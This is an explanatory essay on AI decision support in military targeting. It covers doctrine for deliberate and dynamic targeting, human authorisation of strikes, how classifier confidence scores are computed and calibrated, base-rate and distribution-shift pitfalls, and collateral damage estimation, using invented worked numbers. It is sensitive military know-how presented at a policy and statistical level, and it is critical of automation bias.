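# AI Confidence Estimates and Human Authorisation of Lethal Strikes

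## What decision support does before a strike, and what the human authorises

A decision-support system is software that gathers, sorts or assesses information and advises a person, who makes the decision. Such systems date from the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces their development from early versions that followed decision trees written by engineers to current ones that learn patterns from data and can pick vehicles out of video, sift intercepted calls or draft a briefing. The output may be a description (this object looks like a tank), a forecast (the tank will probably move tonight) or a prescription (strike it with this weapon). One system may produce any or all of these, as Blanchard and Bruun point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace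 Research Institute.

In one proposed use of AI in war, software estimates how likely it is that a target is what it seems and how many civilians a strike might harm, but only a human authorises fire. The general approach of using AI to inform a human decision instead of replacing the human who makes it is called augmented intelligence. How much that human has left to decide depends on what other people and programs have already decided, and American military doctrine describes the sequence in some detail.

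### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) defines targeting as choosing targets, ranking them and matching a response to each. It defines a target as an entity or object that performs some function for the enemy. NATO's *AJP 3.9* defines a target more broadly, as any area, structure, object, person or group that a force might act against, and the United States entered a reservation to this definition.

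Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about early enough to schedule. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, that normally means 72 to 96 hours ahead. Staff list nominated targets, choose weapons, estimate civilian harm for targets that raise concern, and write the result into an air tasking order, which schedules a day's missions. They assign some planned targets a time slot and keep others "on call", such as a building to be attacked only once a particular person arrives there.

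Dynamic targeting handles targets that appear or change after the order has gone out, and it may have to finish within minutes. The U.S. Air Force considers the steps of dynamic targeting different from those of deliberate targeting only in timing.

Who may approve a strike also varies. For planned missions, the joint force commander approves the target list, and authority to engage then passes down to the operators who fly them. For dynamic targets, the U.S. Air Force wants the command post with the best information about events to hold that authority, so a crew may have to wait for clearance from someone outside the aircraft. A few sensitive targets need approval from above the joint force commander. The authoriser, the person with the authority to approve or refuse a particular strike, can therefore be a general, a staff officer in an operations centre or a member of the crew.

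In *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting*, Odom, a retired American brigadier general, observes that army divisions in large exercises uniformly drop their deliberate plan on the day and strike dynamically. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a US Army War College paper, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff expect much the same in a war between major armies, because mobile vehicles will have moved since the planners last saw them. If they are right, most targeting will happen when people have the least time to check the software's output.

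### One strike through the cycle

Dynamic targeting has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. Planned targets go through it too, mainly to confirm that earlier decisions still hold. In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a drone circles above a valley road in wartime, and software scans its video.

The find step begins when the software outlines a shape beside a barn and labels it a truck-mounted rocket launcher, with a confidence score of 0.91. A confidence score is the number, usually from 0 to 1, that a system assigns to its own classification. An analyst looks at the image and decides to pursue the object at once. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also allow the analyst to hand it to the deliberate planners, keep watching it, discard it, or enter it on the no-strike list.

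Fixing the target means establishing what it is and where it is. Software can compare the video with yesterday's satellite image and a radio intercept, refine the coordinates and estimate how long the truck will stay. A person then declares positive identification, the military standard for being certain that a target is lawful before attacking it. Under the Joint Chiefs' definition, positive identification comes from observing and analysing the target's appearance, its electronic emissions and its response to a friend-or-foe signal. The definition contains no percentage, so a score of 0.91 is one piece of evidence, and someone still has to judge whether the score, the intercept and the target's appearance are together enough.

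As the truck drives off, the track step begins, and the software keeps a box around it in each frame until it passes under some trees and the box disappears for forty seconds. A truck comes out on the far side, and an analyst has to decide whether it is the same one. In doctrine, a lost track usually means returning to the fix step, and sometimes to the find step, because the 0.91 confidence estimate was for the truck that went in.

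The fourth step, which doctrine also calls "target", involves most of the decisions and can take the longest. Staff check the truck against the commander's guidance, the no-strike list, the rules of engagement (the directives that limit when forces may fight) and the law of war. Software can do much of the preparation. It might estimate that two people are in a farmhouse by the road, find which aircraft and weapons are within reach, and rank the options. The top option might be to fire a small missile after the truck has passed the farmhouse.

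Three principles of international humanitarian law, another name for the law of war, govern the check:

- Distinction obliges forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians keep their protection unless, and only for as long as, they take a direct part in the fighting.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
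- Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians: doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing means and timing that reduce the harm, and calling the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

Under the principle of distinction, whether the truck is a lawful target depends on whether it carries rockets or drainpipes. The risk to the two people in the farmhouse is a question of proportionality, and waiting until the truck has passed them is a precaution. Software can quantify some of this, but none of the three principles sets a numerical threshold for deciding whether to strike.

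The authoriser approves the strike. In the engage step, someone transmits the order, and the crew must receive and understand it. Identification continues throughout, so a crew member who sees a cyclist draw level with the truck can report it, and that change may reverse the decision. In the assess step, software can compare images from before and after the strike, while people judge whether the launcher is out of action and whether to recommend a second strike.

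In real operations, the steps overlap and repeat. An armed drone carries both sensors and weapons, so finding and fixing can happen almost together, and the U.S. Air Force acknowledges that the target and engage steps may then follow without a lengthy approval. It also says that acting this quickly reduces coordination and so increases the risk to friendly troops and civilians, which commanders must weigh against the risk of letting the target go. Software may also have shaped the case for a strike before the drone took off. Blanchard and Bruun note reports of systems that build target lists days ahead by comparing people's habits and movements with those of existing suspects.

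### Detection, nomination, recommendation, authorisation

Much argument about "AI targeting" runs together four outputs that the invented strike keeps apart.

| Output | In the invented strike | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The object by the barn is a rocket launcher, 0.91 | Whether the label is correct |
| Target nomination | The truck goes forward as a candidate for attack | Whether an attack would be lawful, useful or possible |
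| Strike recommendation | One small missile, after the truck passes the farmhouse | Whether anyone should fire it |
| Authorisation to fire | The authoriser approves this strike on this truck | Whether the facts still hold when the crew fires |

Official vocabulary is confusing because the Joint Chiefs of Staff use "nominate" both for passing along a new detection for further work and for proposing a way to attack it. Software can produce a detection, a nomination or a recommendation, but no confidence score, however high, amounts to an authorisation. An authorisation permits a crew to act and puts a person's name to the act.

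Wood and colleagues argue that an objection to one kind of military AI often doesn't apply to another, and they treat software that processes intelligence separately from software that nominates targets or recommends action. A poor translation of an intercepted call and a poor ranking of targets can both lead to a wrongful strike, but the two errors need different remedies, and different people are in a position to notice them.

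### In the loop, on the loop

A weapon with a human *in* the loop attacks only targets that a person has selected. The Pentagon calls such weapons semi-autonomous. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It can still have a human *on* the loop, which a definition cited in *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes as someone who oversees the robot's use of force and can override it.

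Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require a human in the loop, although people often assume it does. The governing text is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a directive that the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and reissued in 2023. It calls for a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

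"Appropriate" has no official definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, recalls that American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level changes with the setting. Even the meaning of "in the loop" can be unclear. Tan imagines a commander who approves a drone swarm's attack on a particular formation of tanks. If the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, it is unclear whether the commander's choice of target still covers each tank the swarm then hunts down. In July 2026 the directive was under a 90-day review.

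Blanchard and Bruun describe the difference between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons in terms of risk. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something intervenes. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only if a person accepts the error and acts on it. The safeguard is therefore the person's ability to challenge the output, but that ability is limited. An authoriser can reject the system's identification of a launcher on the screen, but would find it much harder to notice that the civilian estimate has left out a family.

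The same hardware can serve as decision support or as an autonomous weapon, depending on a setting. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. In manual mode, the system detects and selects a target, and an operator decides whether to engage it. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target on its own.

### The proposal and the doubt about it

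Lowrance and colleagues make the proposal most explicitly. They assume a war with thousands of targets a day, where having an analyst re-inspect every detection would create a queue and give the enemy time to move or shoot. So they design a controller, a program that determines at each stage whether a person has to check the machine's work. Its inputs include the confidence score, the estimated likelihood of collateral damage or of hitting friendly troops, and the amount of risk the commander has chosen to accept. They always reserve the last stage, "validation and authorization", for humans.

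Supporters of decision support claim two benefits. The first is fewer errors, because software doesn't tire and combat stress doesn't distort its output as it does people's judgement. Lowrance and colleagues concede that a classifier trained on summer images of exposed vehicles is likely to struggle with half-hidden ones in winter, but they reply that people under pressure make mistakes too. The second benefit is faster decisions, which is easier to believe because a machine can plainly search a wide area faster than a room of analysts can. Whether there will be fewer errors depends on how the person and the software perform together, which can't be determined from the software's accuracy alone.

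The two benefits also conflict, because much of the time saved comes from removing human checks that catch errors. In the invented strike, a score of 0.91 might be high enough for the launcher to skip the analyst at the find step, and perhaps later checks too, so that the authoriser would be the first person to examine the target. Lowrance and colleagues accept more risk at the early stages partly because a human verifies the target at the end, so their approach relies heavily on that final check.

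The main doubt is whether the human's final approval will become a formality. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the human may become a "passive approver" of the system's recommendations. One suspected cause is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Wood and colleagues add action bias, the tendency to prefer doing something over doing nothing. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate targets.

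*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an explainer from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, describes a fictional case. Software rates a man's likelihood of belonging to the enemy force at seven out of ten, the lowest score at which the system classes someone as a member. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the rating. Commanders are told the matter is urgent and quickly approve the next step, sending a surveillance drone. The story doesn't show how often this happens, but its three-minute review can be used to estimate workload. At 2,000 recommendations a day, such reviews would take 100 hours, which would require just over four officers working at all times. Each extra minute per target would add another 33 hours. Lowrance and colleagues would spread the load by giving more officers the authority to approve targets and by letting a busy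 headquarters pass targets to a quieter one. With enough officers, that could allow time for a real review, if commanders chose to use the time that way and not on more targets.

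## How a system computes its confidence in a target's identity

In the invented strike, the software gave the object beside the barn a confidence score of 0.91. Such scores usually come from a deep neural network, a program made of many layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers tune the network's settings on labelled example images. The score looks like a probability, but whether anyone should treat it as one depends on how the engineers trained and tested the network, how common launchers are in the area, and how closely the new image resembles the training images.

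### From pixels to scores

A computer receives a video frame or radar image as a grid of numbers. Detection means finding the objects in the grid and drawing a box around each, and classification means labelling each box. Many networks do both at once. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a study of how detectors handle unfamiliar objects, describes the usual arrangement, in which the network outputs boxes with scores for a fixed list of categories and the software discards every box that scores below a threshold. An object that scores too low therefore doesn't appear on the analyst's screen.

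The last layer of the network produces one raw number for each category, called a logit, which can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the logits into scores:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for category $i$, and $k$ is the number of categories. Suppose the list has three categories (rocket launcher, cargo truck and bus) and their logits are 5.0, 2.5 and 1.0. The exponentials are about 148.4, 12.2 and 2.7, and their sum is 163.3. Dividing each by the sum gives 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and the software reports the largest value, 0.91 for rocket launcher.

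The formula guarantees only that the scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, which is also true of an untrained network. This doesn't justify the claim by Lowrance and colleagues that each score can be read as the probability that the target is in the image. Their design uses these scores to decide when a person must check the machine's work.

The fixed list of categories is a problem when the object belongs to none of them. If the object is a combine harvester, for example, the scores for launcher, truck and bus still add up to 1. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of −5.0, −7.5 and −9.0 would produce the same 0.91, although they might mean that the object fits none of the categories well.

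Training can also make the scores too extreme. Engineers usually adjust the network to minimise $-\log p$, where $p$ is the score it gives to the correct label. With unlimited data this would be a good way to get accurate probabilities, since the average loss is lowest when the scores match the true probabilities. But the training set is finite, and a large network can learn to label every image in it correctly. After that, the loss keeps falling as the gaps between the logits widen, so further training pushes the scores towards 1 whether or not the network is getting better at recognising new images. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found this pattern in the networks of its day, whose confidence became less accurate even as they made fewer classification errors. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes a network for detecting whether an image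 contains a vehicle, whose scores were too close to 0 and 1.

### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the cases that a calibrated classifier scores at 0.9, about 90% should be correct. To measure it, engineers run the classifier on labelled images that they kept out of training, sort the results into bins by score, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of correct labels. The most common summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

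$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m \rvert$$

$M$ is the number of bins, $n_m$ the number of cases in bin $m$, $N$ the total number of cases, $\text{acc}_m$ the share of correct labels in the bin, and $\text{conf}_m$ the average score in the bin. The results below, for 1,000 detections, are invented.

| Score range | Cases | Average score | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
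|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.060 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.74 | | **0.100** |

An ECE of 0.10 means the scores are off by ten percentage points on average. The launcher's score of 0.91 falls in the top bin, where only 84% of the labels were correct.

ECE ignores the direction of errors, so an overly cautious classifier can get the same figure as an overconfident one, although the two would lead to different targeting mistakes. Averaging also hides local errors, as *Galaxy Morphology Classification* (2026), an astronomy paper, points out. One remedy is to report the largest gap as well, which is 0.12 in the table. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, still prefer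 ECE because the largest gap can depend on a few odd cases or on where the bin edges fall. Most scores from a well-trained network also fall in the top bins, so *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses a version of ECE in which every bin holds the same number of cases.

A system can also have a good overall calibration figure but be badly calibrated in particular conditions. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) plotted accuracy minus confidence for several models that label satellite images, separately for clear and cloudy regions, and some were consistently overconfident under cloud. A commander who plans to use a system in winter needs to know how well it is calibrated in those conditions.

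A good score has to distinguish launchers from everything else, as well as be calibrated. If 2% of the vehicles in an area are launchers, software that gives every vehicle a launcher score of 0.02 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone tell which vehicles are launchers.

### Correcting the scores

Engineers can often improve calibration without retraining the network. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes the standard method, temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive constant $T$, the "temperature", before applying softmax. Engineers choose the $T$ that makes the scores best fit a separate set of labelled images. With $T = 2$, the launcher's logits become 2.5, 1.25 and 0.5, and the scores become 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10.

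The launcher still ranks first, because dividing every score by the same constant doesn't change their order. Temperature scaling therefore leaves accuracy unchanged, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes, so the network makes the same mistakes with lower confidence.

Lee and Kim compared several correction methods on images of military vehicles from MSTAR, a public collection that American military researchers released in the 1990s. It has been the field's main benchmark ever since. The images come from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. Lee and Kim trained networks on images taken from 15° above the ground and tested them on images from 17° or 30°, sometimes using only a tenth of the training images. Temperature scaling improved calibration most consistently. Two older methods, which estimate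 accuracy separately for different ranges of scores, helped little and sometimes made calibration worse. With a tenth of the training images, one of these methods had an ECE of 0.300 under one choice of settings and 0.062 under another. A calibration figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who chose the settings and which images they tested on.

### Base rates

Even an accurate system can be wrong about most of the vehicles it flags if the base rate, the share of real targets among everything it examines, is low.

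Suppose software examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are rocket launchers, and flags 95% of the launchers and 5% of the other vehicles. It correctly flags 19 launchers and wrongly flags 49 other vehicles, so only about 28% of the 68 flagged vehicles are launchers. If launchers and other vehicles were equally common, 95% of the flagged vehicles would be launchers.

| Launchers per 1,000 vehicles | Correct flags | False alarms | Chance that a flagged vehicle is a launcher |
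|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 5 | 4.75 | 49.75 | 9% |

The calculation is easier with odds. Before the software runs, the odds that a vehicle is a launcher are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The software flags 95% of launchers and 5% of other vehicles, so a flag is 19 times as likely for a launcher. Multiplying the original odds by 19 gives odds of 19 to 49 that a flagged vehicle is a launcher.

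Base rates affect confidence scores in the same way. Suppose engineers calibrated the software on a test set in which half the vehicles were launchers. In that set, a score of 0.91 meant a 91% chance that a vehicle was a launcher, or odds of about 10 to 1. On a road where one vehicle in 50 is a launcher, the starting odds are 49 times lower, so the same score implies odds of roughly 10 to 49, a chance of about 17%. The error comes from the change in base rate, not from a fault in the network. Correcting it exactly would require knowing the new base rate, and in a war nobody has an exact count of the enemy's launchers.

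Analysts can raise the base rate by pointing the software at places where other intelligence suggests launchers are hiding. Searching a whole region lowers it, because most of what the system examines will be ordinary traffic. False alarms are therefore most likely to outnumber real targets in fast searches of wide areas, which are among the main attractions of decision support.

### A second look

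The obvious response to a doubtful flag is to look again. In the example, a second look with the same error rates would flag about 18 of the 19 real launchers and only two or three of the 49 false alarms. A vehicle flagged twice would be a launcher 88% of the time. But the system would miss about two of the original 20 launchers on at least one look.

This improvement depends on the errors being independent, meaning that a mistake on the first look does not make a mistake on the second more likely. If pipes on a lorry led the software to mistake it for a launcher, it will probably make the same mistake in the next frame. If the second look repeats every error, the chance stays at 28%. If it repeats half of the false alarms, the chance rises only to about 42%. Thirty frames of video therefore usually provide far less evidence than thirty independent observations.

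Averaging the outputs of several networks doesn't necessarily solve this. *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio, 2025) reports an experiment with 25 networks of the same design, trained on the same radar images from different random starting points. When the training set combined 250 real images with a larger number of simulated ones, averaging raised accuracy on known vehicle types from 86% for a single network to 92%. When the networks trained only on simulated images, averaging lowered accuracy from 43% to 35%. All 25 had learned from the same imperfect simulations, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right.

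A different kind of sensor is more likely to make different mistakes. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines information from sources such as satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media. In the invented strike, a radio intercept from the barn would support the launcher label much more strongly than another frame of the same video. But combining sources can create false agreement. If an analyst interprets an ambiguous intercept as being about rockets because the software has already labelled a launcher, the intercept is no longer separate evidence.

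A person can also provide the second look, if they can interpret the image. That is often difficult with radar, where vehicles appear as patches of bright dots. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) says that only a well-trained and experienced eye can distinguish subtle differences between such images. An authoriser without that training would have little basis for disagreeing with the label.

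### Unfamiliar places and vehicles

All of these calculations assume that the software's error rates are the same in use as in testing. Those rates can be much higher in use if the data differs from what the system was trained or tested on, a problem called distribution shift.

In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a modern network to identify the ten vehicle types in MSTAR, a radar benchmark, and it reached 99.1% accuracy. Shaya then blanked out a large square in the middle of every image, which removed the vehicle and left only a thin frame of ground, and retrained the network. It still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Evidently the ground differed between vehicle types, and a network could learn to recognise the ground instead of the vehicle.

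That result shows that the shortcut was available, but not how much the original network relied on it. A more direct test used ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of surroundings. A network trained in two of the surroundings scored 96.8% on new images from those two and 22.8% on images from the other three. When Shaya trained it on the vehicles alone, with the background removed, accuracy in the new surroundings rose to 30.8%. The network had been relying on the background, but removing it recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy. A network that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better, at 16.8%.

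Accuracy also depended on the viewing angle. It averaged 57% when the nearest training images were taken from an angle 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Shaya measured accuracy but didn't record the network's confidence. But a confidence score calibrated in conditions where 97% of labels are correct would be far too high in conditions where 23% are, unless the score fell just as steeply.

Ordinary cameras have similar problems. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) used a general-purpose image model to classify military vehicles in three public videos from Ukraine. It was right 81% of the time in one video, 88% in another and 45% in the third, depending on video quality. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested widely used detectors on new military footage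 from France and Norway, some with snow, rain and half-hidden vehicles. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, without saying which vehicles were military. The best one scored almost 30% out of 100% on average precision, which falls when a detector misses objects or raises false alarms. Additional training on civilian drone footage improved results for views from the air but worsened them for views from the ground. Infrared cameras can work at night, but *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) notes that their images also vary with the weather, time of day, altitude and sensor.

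None of these networks is a fielded military system, and armed forces have private archives of images to train on. Liezenga and colleagues concluded mainly that such training is still essential. Still, the results show how large the drop can be when a system is moved somewhere new, as tends to happen in war.

The software may also encounter a type of vehicle that it has never seen. Shaya simulated a partly filled reference library, in which 30 vehicle types had training images from the angle used in the test and ten had images only from another angle. When the angles were 45° apart, the network identified the ten types correctly 9% of the time and labelled 89.5% of their images as one of the other 30. When no type had images from the test angle, it identified the ten correctly 22% of the time, so adding images of some vehicles had made it worse at recognising the others. Someone watching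 the system would have had trouble noticing, because it still identified the 30 types correctly 69% of the time.

An enemy can cause distribution shift on purpose. Armies have long hidden their equipment and built decoys, and a force that knows its opponent uses recognition software has a reason to make its equipment look unlike the training data. This makes errors harder to predict from past tests, because they become most common where the enemy has worked hardest to cause them.

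### Letting the software decline to answer

A classifier can abstain when its confidence is low, giving no label and passing the image to a person. The simplest rule is to abstain whenever the confidence score is below a cut-off. In the invented calibration table, the classifier was right in 74% of all cases. If it had labelled only the cases that scored 0.9 or more, it would have been right in 84% of them, and analysts would have had to examine the other 500.

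Confidence scores help when mistakes get low ones, but mistakes about unfamiliar objects often don't. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) removed one type of ship at a time (cargo ships, tankers or fishing vessels) from the training data of radar classifiers, then tested whether low confidence would reveal the missing type. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen ship of the missing type gets lower confidence than a randomly chosen ship of a familiar type. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance. Across two datasets and three ship types, the best model's AUROC for softmax confidence ranged from 42% to 75%. In three of the six tests it was below 50%, so even the best model tended to give higher confidence to ships of the missing type than to ships of familiar types.

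Other signals sometimes work better. Awais and colleagues also measured how far each image lay from the average training image of each ship type, using the network's internal description. This distance reached 88% for tankers in one dataset but 48% in the other. They also tried a popular method that switches off random parts of the network and checks whether the answer changes. It stayed close to 50% throughout, perhaps because they applied it only to the last few layers.

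Engineers can also train a network to reject targets of unknown types. Flynn and colleagues did this by including some vehicles labelled only "unknown" in the training data, then testing with unknown vehicles of other types. With 250 real training images, a single network achieved an AUROC of 91%, and averaging 25 networks raised it to 95%. Both results are much better than those for ships. However, the single network's accuracy fell from 86% on known types to 71% when it also had to reject unknown vehicles. Averaging 25 networks raised this accuracy only to 74%, largely because they still mistook unknown vehicles for two of the known types.

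Methods for spotting unfamiliar images can miss some unfamiliar objects. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested such methods on images, including medical photographs of skin, that contained something that didn't belong. When the object was hard to detect, the methods usually did better if it resembled the part of the image that the network relied on, for example in colour. A safeguard of this kind might therefore miss an object that looks nothing like a target. The experiments did not involve military images, so it is unclear how far this applies to targeting.

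Shaya suggests a rule that doesn't use the network's confidence. A radar system always records the angle from which it took an image, so software could compare that angle with that of the nearest reference image of each vehicle type and send the case to an analyst if the gap is large. This would catch one common cause of error, but it wouldn't detect an unknown vehicle or a new landscape.

Conformal prediction offers a more formal approach. Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, describe it as a way to produce a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. One simple version works as follows:

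1. Choose an acceptable error rate $\epsilon$, say 10%.
2. Run the classifier on $n$ labelled images that it did not train on. For each, calculate $s = 1 - p$, where $p$ is the score it gave to the true label. A large $s$ means that the truth surprised the classifier.
3. Sort these values from smallest to largest and find the one at position $(n+1)(1-\epsilon)$, rounded up. With 99 images and $\epsilon$ = 10%, it is the 90th. Call it $q$.
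4. For a new image, output every label with $1 - p \leq q$.

If $q$ were 0.94, the set would include every label that scored at least 0.06. For the object beside the barn, the set would be "rocket launcher or cargo truck". This is arguably more useful to an analyst than "rocket launcher, 0.91", because it shows which alternative to rule out.

The method works with any classifier, even a badly calibrated one, but its guarantee depends on exchangeability, which roughly means that the new image could just as well have been one of the calibration images. *Spatial-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2024) states this condition explicitly. A change of season or landscape, or an enemy who adapts, would violate the condition.

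The guarantee also holds only on average. If 2% of vehicles are ambulances, the sets could leave out the correct label for half of the ambulances and still contain the correct label for 90% of all vehicles. As *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains, the chosen probability describes how often the procedure succeeds, not the chance that a particular answer is right. It also warns against adapting the method to give a single label, because the method can then report very high confidence for an unfamiliar object. The usual calculation gives higher confidence the worse the second-best label fits, and an unfamiliar object can fit every label very badly.

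Several methods can make a classifier indicate uncertainty, but none works reliably in every setting. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of radar target recognition, still lists measuring uncertainty and recognising unfamiliar inputs among the tasks for future research.

### What testing can establish

Engineers can often list the ways older, rule-based software might fail and check each one. Alblas and colleagues point out that this is impossible for image classifiers, because there are far too many possible images. Engineers have to judge a classifier by its behaviour on a finite sample.

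If a system makes no errors in 300 independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate in those conditions is below 1%. But 300 frames from one video are not 300 independent trials, and the result applies only to conditions like those in the test. A test on only the two better Ukrainian videos would have suggested that the classifier was right more than 80% of the time, with no warning of its lower accuracy on the third.

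Overall accuracy can also hide a system's failure to recognise rare categories. In one test by Awais and colleagues, a network trained on one set of ship images correctly identified about 64.5% of the ships in another, but only because it labelled nearly everything a cargo ship and 64.5% of the ships were cargo ships. It recognised none of the tankers or fishing vessels. Averaging the accuracy for each type gives 33.3%, the same as guessing. A targeting system could likewise have high overall accuracy while failing to recognise the rare vehicles that most need protection, such as ambulances or school buses.

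Test results also depend on the accuracy of the labels. If 5% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect classifier will appear 95% accurate, and one that has learned the same mistakes may score higher. Mislabelled training images are a recognised problem in radar target recognition, and *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) proposes a method for handling them.

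Outdated intelligence causes a different kind of error, which image tests can miss completely. Software may correctly match a building to a database entry labelled "barracks" years after the army moved out. A score of 0.99 could be justified for the image match even though the building is no longer a barracks. To catch the error, someone has to check when the entry was last confirmed and what has happened at the site since.

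Testing can continue after a system enters service, but feedback in war is patchy. Lowrance and colleagues recommend adding false alarms to the training data as analysts find them. They also want analysts to spot-check images without cues from the software, because missed targets trigger no alert. Even false alarms may go unnoticed if a strike destroys the evidence of what the object was. The cases with known answers will then be mostly easy ones, and a calibration estimate based on them will probably be too favourable.

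### From an object's label to a person's legal status

Even if the score is well calibrated, the base rate is right and the image is familiar, the score measures only confidence in a label. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a paper for the Australian Army by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes software that sorts objects into categories such as "building", "vehicle" or "person", provided that the object is in its digital library. Categories like these do not establish whether a force may lawfully and deliberately attack a particular object or person.

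Some objects, such as rocket launchers, are military by their nature, so a correct label largely establishes their status. The label "truck" establishes much less, because a truck's status usually depends on its load, as in the invented strike.

The gap is much wider for people. A man with a rifle may be an enemy soldier, but he may also be a police officer, a guard or a farmer protecting his animals. It is unlawful to attack even an enemy soldier if he has surrendered or his wounds have left him unable to fight. Suppose software detects a rifle in an image with a well-calibrated score of 0.95, and one in five men who carry rifles in this district belongs to the enemy force. The chance that the man is an armed member of that force is then 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. A better camera wouldn't improve the 0.2 figure, because it comes from knowledge of the district.

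Some labels blur this distinction. In the fictional strike that Airwars describes, software watches four people load crates into trucks and classifies them as "military-aged males" from their size and gait. The label combines a guess about age and sex with a hint that they are combatants, although most men of military age in most places are civilians. Facial recognition has a similar limit, because even a correct match supplies only a name. Wood and colleagues also consider it unclear how reliable Clearview AI's system is. The American company has offered the system to Ukraine and says it has collected 10 billion images of faces.

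Other software estimates status directly, like the rating out of ten in the same fictional strike, which is based on phone records, social media and contacts. Airwars says that such models often classify too many civilians as combatants, but gives no error rates. Reliable rates would be hard to get because, while an engineer can check a "rocket launcher" label by inspecting the vehicle, the only available check on "member of the enemy force" may be an earlier intelligence assessment. If that assessment was wrong and the software learned from it, a test would count the repeated mistake as a correct answer. A rating of seven out of ten might then measure how closely the software agrees with past analysts, but not how often those analysts were right.

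## Estimating harm to civilians

A strike on a correctly identified target can still kill civilians nearby, so the authoriser needs a forecast of civilian harm as well as a judgement about the target's identity. This forecast, called a collateral damage estimate, covers harm to both civilians and civilian objects from an attack on a military target. It helps a commander judge proportionality and can lead planners to choose a different weapon or time.

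*No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), a Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction that applies across the US military, gives the fullest public account of how American forces make these estimates. According to Defense Daily, a trade newspaper, a classified edition has since replaced it, so current practice may differ in ways outsiders can't see.

Under the instruction, the estimate is advice, and staff should not use it as their only reason to hold fire on a lawful target. Doctrine from CICDE (2014), the French armed forces' joint centre for doctrine, similarly describes the method as "a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework".

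### Five questions and five levels

American regional commands keep no-strike lists of protected places, such as hospitals, schools and mosques. A place can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, and staff may then take it off the list. Before any attack, the instruction requires answers to five questions:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected places or hazards, such as stored chemicals, within reach of the weapon's effects?
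3. Could a different weapon or method spare them and still achieve the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties would the attack probably cause?
5. Would that harm be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and does a more senior commander have to decide?

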